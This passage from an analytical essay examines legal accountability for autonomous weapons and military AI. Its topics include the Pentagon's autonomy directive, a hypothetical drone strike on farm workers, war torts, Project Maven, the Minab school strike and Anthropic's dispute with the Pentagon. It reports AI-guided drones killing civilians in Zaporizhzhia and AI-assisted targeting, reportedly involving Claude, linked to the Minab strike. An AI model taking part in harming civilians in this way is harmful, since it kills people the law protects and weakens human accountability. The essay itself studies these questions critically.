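The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon in June to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The memorandum's passage on accountability makes commanders answerable for protecting Americans' free speech, privacy and civil liberties. It does not mention civilians whom a weapon kills abroad, although elsewhere it requires AI systems to comply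 with applicable laws.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the secretary of defense must tell the congressional defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and give reasons. The secretary must also report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the United States has approved and deployed. These duties make it harder to loosen the rules unnoticed, though they don't help the victim of a particular strike.

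The new version may also have to cover targeting software. CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, along with the drone that delivers the explosive. That would matter for accountability, because a targeting program outside the definition can bypass the directive's tests and approvals even if its errors kill people. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is organising to use the weapons. On 2 December, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on plans for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

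### One strike in three versions

An invented case shows where these rules work. An American colonel sends a drone over a farming valley behind enemy lines. The drone circles for an hour, looking for truck-mounted rocket launchers and diving on any it finds. It dives on a tractor pulling a trailer of irrigation pipes and kills nine farm workers.

Suppose the colonel had read in a test report that the software confuses loaded farm trailers with rocket launchers, and had launched the drone anyway. This is close to the easiest case for a prosecutor. Crootof explains that war crimes require someone to act "willfully", which can include recklessness as well as intent, depending on the offence. The colonel knew of a serious risk to civilians and took it. A court martial could also convict the colonel of neglect of duty. If a lieutenant had launched the drone recklessly and the colonel had known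 and done nothing, command responsibility would apply as usual, because the subordinate would be a person.

Even here there are gaps in the law. The International Criminal Court generally requires proof that the accused meant to cause the result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. If the software makes this mistake once in fifty flights, recklessness is much easier to prove than intent or knowledge. The families would also struggle to sue. A manufacturer that had hidden the defect would lose the protection it gets for following government specifications, but the immunity for acts of war could still defeat the claim.

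Suppose nobody knew of a defect, but the army had tested the drone only over open desert. If the colonel knew this and took the risk, the case is much like the last one. More probably, the colonel never asked about the testing. That is negligence, which is not normally enough for a war crime. Command responsibility does not make the colonel liable either, since no subordinate committed a crime and no alarming information reached the colonel.

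Military discipline fits this case well. The directive requires appropriate care, and the test records would show that the drone was never meant for farmland. The United States has probably also breached its duty to take feasible precautions, and Human Rights Watch itself accepts that it would be relatively easy to hold the state responsible. So Dunlap has a good answer here if the army investigates honestly, though the families may still feel that a reprimand is a poor response to nine deaths.

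Finally, suppose the army had tested the drone over farms for months without an error, but a rare reflection from wet pipes then triggered a fault that no reasonable test would have found. The colonel took every precaution. Nobody acted with intent, recklessness or even negligence, so there is no one to convict or discipline. The state may not have broken the law of armed conflict either, because the colonel could not reasonably have expected the deaths. The manufacturer is probably immune, and the families have no good claim against anyone.

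This is a real gap, but other weapons have it too. If a fin jammed on an ordinary guided bomb and sent it into the tractor, the result would be the same. Dunlap's comparison with other weapons is strongest here. Autonomy could still widen the gap, because complicated software can fail in more ways than a fin, and every drone running it has the same fault. But if the army learns the cause of a fault and keeps flying the drones over farms, the next failure is foreseeable, and the strike should be treated like one caused by a known defect.

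In practice, the worst problem may be telling these cases apart. A colonel who never checked the test conditions has an incentive to say that nobody could have foreseen the failure. Human Rights Watch expects judges who know little about software to be reluctant to question such a claim, and the Lieber Institute warns that inscrutable algorithms make intent or negligence very hard to prove. The army holds the drone's records and the test data, and the families are unlikely to see either. Even if Dunlap's legal tools are adequate in principle, they could fail because nobody can establish what happened.

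### Liability without a guilty person

Crootof thinks an autonomous weapon will inevitably commit a serious violation one day without any human acting intentionally or recklessly. It might sink a cruise ship, destroy a village or shoot down a passenger jet. Crootof agrees with Human Rights Watch that nobody could then be guilty of a war crime, but thinks that nobody should be, since a criminal conviction is a judgement that someone did moral wrong. Crootof instead proposes a "war tort", by analogy with the civil wrongs for which people can sue each other. The state that used the weapon would be liable for the harm, and the victims would not have to find a guilty individual.

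In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. The settlement is something like a precedent for a war tort, but it took almost eight years and depended on American consent. A war tort would make such payments an obligation.

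Human Rights Watch's objection that no-fault compensation deters nobody is less convincing when the state pays. The government chose the weapon, tested it and can fix it, so it is a sensible party to charge for its failures. But $61.8 million is very little compared with the American defence budget. Crootof's scheme also needs careful drafting. If it covers only violations of the law of armed conflict, a state could argue that the wet pipes caused an accident rather than a violation, and the families would again get nothing. Governments that refuse to ban these weapons may also be reluctant to accept automatic liability for them.

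Dickinson, a law professor at George Washington University, looks for accountability inside the armed forces. "Administrative accountability", as Dickinson calls it, covers the inquiries, non-criminal penalties and reforms that a military can order after a suspected violation. It requires no proof of criminal intent, and it can change an organisation as well as punish a person. After the colonel's negligent strike, for example, an inquiry could end the colonel's career and stop anyone from launching the drone outside its tested conditions. Kunduz is a fair example of the method and its limits, because the discipline there satisfied few of the people who wanted a criminal investigation.

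Dickinson admits that all this depends on officials being willing to act. But permanent procedures also, less obviously, create a group of experts inside the government who come to take the rules seriously and may prevent violations that no court would ever hear about. Dickinson's proposal is the closest of these to Dunlap's position, because it builds on systems that armed forces already have. Dickinson is also more candid about criminal law, expecting it to fall short in many cases.

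Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes that there will always be gaps in accountability for targeting mistakes. Bo also rejects the claim that autonomous weapons will aim with unprecedented accuracy compared with humans, and considers the comparison itself flawed. These arguments weaken the accountability case for a ban, but they also undercut the promise of better aim, which advocates of the weapons might have used to excuse an occasional unpunished mistake. The comparison is odd in the colonel's case, because people wrote the software, tested it and chose the valley.

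Another approach is to require enough human control that someone can always be held responsible for an attack. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, sees legal risks in basing this requirement on the general principles of the law of armed conflict, and looks for a basis in human rights law. Human rights law has an advantage for the farm workers' families because it gives victims a right to a remedy, while the law of armed conflict mostly creates duties between the warring parties. But the valley is outside the United States, which has long maintained that the main human rights treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, does not bind it beyond its own territory.

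## Whether military AI makes war more lawful, and whether engineers should build it

Defenders of military AI hope that it will reduce civilian deaths, which courts and inquiries address after they happen. Dunlap's case against bans depends partly on that hope.

The claim that AI makes war more lawful may mean that armies can use it without breaking the law, that it complies with the law better than soldiers do, or that using it reduces the total harm to civilians. These claims need different evidence. AI could make fewer mistakes per attack than soldiers and still increase civilian deaths if armies used it to attack far more often.

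### Hitting the right target

Much of the hope for military AI comes from precision. Lewis (2018), writing for Breaking Defense, argues that technology can reduce the harm of war as well as add to it. Precision-guided and smaller munitions can limit civilian deaths and spare homes, and AI might also save lives.

A precise missile still kills the wrong people if its operators misidentify the target. *The Law of Armed—and Unmanned—Conflict* (Dunlap, November 2021) discusses President Biden's decision to rely more on "over-the-horizon" forces such as drones, which can strike a country where the United States has no troops. That August, an American drone strike in Afghanistan had killed ten civilians. The missile hit the car that the crew had aimed at, but the people watching the car had mistaken an aid worker for a terrorist. Lushenko, in *The Pentagon's Reckoning With Civilian Casualties Is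 A Good Start*, describes the Pentagon's later plan to reduce civilian harm as a response to that strike and the investigations that followed.

Better identification might prevent mistakes like that. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, uses AI to pick out people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. According to Lawfare, special operators who tried an early version found it useless and disconnected it, and its detections were wrong more than half the time. But during one American raid, it picked out a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. A high error rate matters less when someone has time to check each detection. Even a correct detection of a person doesn't show whether they are a combatant.

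Armies can clearly use AI lawfully, as when an analyst treats a detection as a reason to look more closely, but they can also use it very badly. On 6 July 2026, Russia attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with drones that AI guided to their targets and no operator could control. Moffett (2026) writes in *Faster, not wiser* that the drones had been trained to attack fuel canisters, which stood near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near three people who were running for shelter, killing them. Moffett calls this the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians, and thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime.

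The drone took the wrong path, but people had made a more basic mistake by choosing such a crude rule for selecting targets. A fuel canister is a military objective only if it contributes to the fighting, and a camera cannot detect whether it does. Existing law already prohibits such a rule, which supports Dunlap's view that the old principles cover new weapons, but the law did not stop anyone from launching the drones.

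### The hyper-personalization of war

Armies can also use data and cyber tools to find and target individuals, a practice Dunlap (2014) named in the title of his *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs* article, *The Hyper-Personalization of War*. An army that once searched for an enemy brigade might now search for its commander by combining his phone's location, a photograph his cousin posted and a face-recognition match.

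The law of armed conflict does not protect a combatant just because the attacker knows his name. In 1943, American codebreakers learned the itinerary of Admiral Yamamoto, who had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, and American fighters shot down his aircraft. Military lawyers usually treat the shootdown as lawful. The principles that Dunlap applies to every weapon would allow killing the brigade commander on the same grounds, but not killing the cousin, however useful the photograph was.

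Personal data may help an attacker spare civilians. If the data show that an enemy commander drives to work alone at six each morning, an army can strike his car instead of his apartment block. But the data also show that he sleeps at home every night, and an army in a hurry may find it easiest to hit him there, beside his family. The data can also lead an army to target the wrong person, for instance if the commander has given his old phone to his daughter.

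Armies do not always know whom they are attacking, even when they have a lot of data. In 2018, ICRAC, a committee that campaigns for control of military robots, published a letter by academics that criticised "signature strikes". These strikes target people because long-range surveillance suggests they are probably fighters, not because of anything they are known to have done. The rule on doubt about whether someone is a civilian makes such strikes legally riskier than an attack on a known commander.

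America's adversaries have access to the same tools. CEPA, a think tank, warns that every click, like and purchase adds to what an adversary can learn about a person, and that both states and armed groups will use AI to tailor digital operations to individuals. American soldiers leave this kind of data behind too. An enemy may lawfully attack a soldier at home, but not the soldier's children, and data that reveal where the soldier is will often reveal where the children are.

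### Comparing machines with soldiers

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with a soldier who hardly exists, one who sees clearly, reasons calmly and controls his emotions. Real soldiers are often tired, frightened and biased, and they make mistakes.

In August 2009, three platoons landed in darkness on a high ridge in Khowst, Afghanistan, and fought for 27 hours. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), by a former Army Ranger, begins twenty hours into that fight. Ramos uses the experience to argue for human judgement, although Heller's readers could take the title as evidence that people should leave such decisions to machines. The two positions are partly compatible. Soldiers make terrible mistakes, but a soldier who realises he has shot the wrong person can stop and warn the others, whereas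 a faulty program will repeat its mistake on every drone that runs it until someone notices.

Bo, replying to Heller in a symposium on Heller's article, considers the whole comparison between humans and machines flawed. Mitt Regan, a law professor at Georgetown, makes a related point in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Regan on AI-Enabled Weapons and the Law of War* (2026). Regan calls an AI-enabled weapon a "sociotechnical system", in which people, machines and institutional rules together produce the outcome, so looking only at the last moment before firing misses most of the places where something can go wrong.

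Bo's objection changes what an army should measure, but the army could still compare operations that used an AI tool with similar operations that did not, and count the civilians killed in each. Such a count could show that machines do better than humans. Heller's argument does not show this, though it is effective against anyone who assumes that human decisions are safe.

Although Dunlap opposes bans on autonomous weapons, he is cautious about machines. *The Power of Principles* (Fixter, 2026) reports that Dunlap told an audience at Carnegie Mellon University that technology cannot replace human judgement or responsibility. He also described the "speed of relevance", meaning that a decision made too late may no longer matter. When troops call for immediate air support, there may be no time for a lawyer or commander to review the request, and the information may be incomplete, outdated or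 wrong.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile and describes three missiles hitting the compound in rapid succession. Between 170 and 264 students were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. The school stood next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.

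The death toll from the Iranian school strike is uncertain. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, give at least 157 dead, including 120 schoolchildren. Just Security gives at least 165, and Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports Iran's figure of at least 168. Accounts of the American response also differ. Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, wrote in March that the Pentagon had conceded responsibility, but Woodcock and Dorsey wrote in July that it had not yet issued an official statement. Newsweek reported in November that the Pentagon still had not released its findings.

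American officials have confirmed that AI processed intelligence and helped analysts identify potential targets in the operation, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026). That does not establish that AI put the school on a target list. *AI, international law, and the Minab test* cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's AI model Claude together with the Maven Smart System, a later product of Project Maven built with the software company Palantir. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

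Rona writes that the attackers did not know the Guard's navy had stopped using the building some years earlier. If so, a human analyst working from the same outdated record could have made the mistake without AI. AI could still have made it more likely by producing targets faster than anyone could check the records behind them. Attackers have a duty to verify their targets, and software that relies on the same outdated record cannot do that for them.

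Rona also stresses that a breach of the law of armed conflict is not always a war crime. Even an honest mistake can breach the duty to take feasible precautions, if the attackers could have checked the building and did not. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, Bo examines whether commanders could also face criminal liability for a mistaken strike, which depends on the circumstances. Dunlap said in his talk that when a targeting decision goes wrong, people cannot simply blame the technology. Fixter's account of the talk does not link this remark to Minab.

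### Fewer mistakes per strike, but more strikes

AI could make an army's strikes more accurate and still lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose an army makes 100 strikes and 10 hit the wrong target. It then buys an AI system that halves the error rate to 5 per cent but finds targets so quickly that the army makes 300 strikes, 15 of which hit the wrong target. If each mistake kills about as many people as before, the army does more harm once it more than doubles its strikes.

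Fair Observer reports that AI-enabled targeting allowed the United States to make 13,000 strikes in the first 38 days of the war on Iran, or about 340 a day. Nobody outside the armed forces knows the error rate, but even a rate of 1 per cent would mean 130 mistaken strikes.

More strikes do not always mean more harm over a whole war, because they may replace artillery fire that would have killed more people or end the fighting sooner. Those effects are hard to measure, and governments that expected new weapons to shorten wars have often been wrong. At Carnegie Mellon, Dunlap recalled that people once thought artillery could help to end wars, but that it instead became one of the leading causes of battlefield casualties.

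Of the three claims, only the modest one that armies can use AI lawfully has good support. Whether AI follows the law better than soldiers do probably depends on the task and the place. The claim that AI reduces total harm has the least support, and it matters most to people deciding whether to build military AI.

### The Google protest of 2018

In April 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the company's work on Project Maven and promise never to build "warfare technology". The programme could help improve the targeting of drone strikes, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018). According to The Next Web, at least 12 people resigned. Google let the contract expire and adopted principles that ruled out work on weapons and surveillance.

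Robert Work, who was deputy secretary of defense when Maven began, argued that the employees had considered only one side of the question. Engadget (2018) quotes him conceding that the project might lead to "us taking a shot", but adding that it might also save "500 Americans or 500 allies or 500 innocent civilians". He thought the employees had created "an enormous moral hazard" for themselves.

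Dunlap's argument against weapons bans supports Work's, since an army that cannot have a better tool may use a worse one. But when only one company refuses, the army can go to another supplier, which it could not do under a ban. Maven grew after Google left it. The engineers' refusal therefore probably led to fewer deaths than Work feared, but it also did less to stop the military from using AI than they had hoped.

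The employees' letter, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, had a good reply: "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." Whether the software saves the 500 lives Work mentioned depends on how the military uses it, which the engineers do not control. Dunlap's own distinction between a lawful weapon and an unlawful use of it strengthens the employees' point. Software that could spare civilians might also help carry out the signature strikes that the academics' letter condemned, and an engineer may have no way of knowing which it is doing.

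### Anthropic, Google and "any lawful use"

Google dropped its public pledge against weapons work in February 2025, as Fortune (2026) reports. A year later, objections to military uses of AI came from a company itself, not only from employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 26 February 2026 that the company was insisting in contract talks with the Pentagon that the military not use its products for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be allowed "any lawful use". On 4 March it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred the department and its contractors from using Claude in their operations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

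Judge Rita Lin ordered the government to remove the designation on 27 August. She found it was unlawful retaliation that violated Anthropic's freedom of speech, according to a CNN report quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026). In late September, however, a divided federal appeals court panel in Washington ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude (Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). By mid-October, Anthropic had asked that court to reconsider (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

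The Pentagon's "any lawful use" standard resembles Dunlap's rule that a technology used in compliance with the principles of the law of war ought to be lawful. But his rule is about what an army may do and doesn't require a company to sell it the technology. Anthropic can accept that some autonomous weapons are lawful and still decline to supply them, just as a printer may refuse to print a lawful pamphlet.

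A stronger criticism of Anthropic's limits is that they leave out most of what military AI now does. Dorsey (2026) argues in *Testing the Limits* that company "red lines" set a very low bar, because they focus attention on fully autonomous weapons while the companies help build tools that select, prioritise and validate targets for people to approve. If the reports about Iran are right, Claude was doing that kind of work, and a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have prevented it. The Next Web reported that Amodei said in June he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. His ignorance supports the Google protesters' point about control, even though Anthropic had negotiated harder than most companies.

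Workers at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI sided with Anthropic and asked their employers to refuse unrestricted military use, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's Pentagon deal. Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" deserved more deliberation. At Google, more than 100 employees asked Jeff Dean, a chief scientist, to refuse any deal that allowed similar uses.

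In April, more than 580 Google employees went further and asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work. "We know that these systems can centralize power and that they do make mistakes," they wrote in a letter quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). They also argued that Google could not monitor or limit what the military did on classified networks cut off from the internet. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reports that Google nevertheless signed a deal for "any lawful governmental purpose", on the same terms as OpenAI and xAI. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former researcher describes campaigning against such a deal, and claims to have defied the company but not to have won.

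Laura Nolan, who left Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened tech workers since 2018. Short of refusing the work entirely, engineers who stay could still ask for information such as error rates from the field and an account of what their software recommended before a strike went wrong. The military has secrets to protect, but inspectors with security clearances could review these records without publishing them. The records would help show whether the software was saving lives, so engineers who believe Work's argument have as much reason to ask for them as those who doubt it.

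Working closely with an army can also affect an engineer's legal protection. At Carnegie Mellon, Dunlap described a "democratization of lethality", in which individuals and private companies play direct roles in war. He mentioned Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukrainian forces use, and Microsoft's help against cyberattacks on Ukraine. Writing general-purpose software in California almost certainly does not count as taking a direct part in hostilities, any more than making rifles in a factory does. An engineer who adjusts a targeting model in the middle of an operation, for the officers running it, is much closer to taking a direct part.
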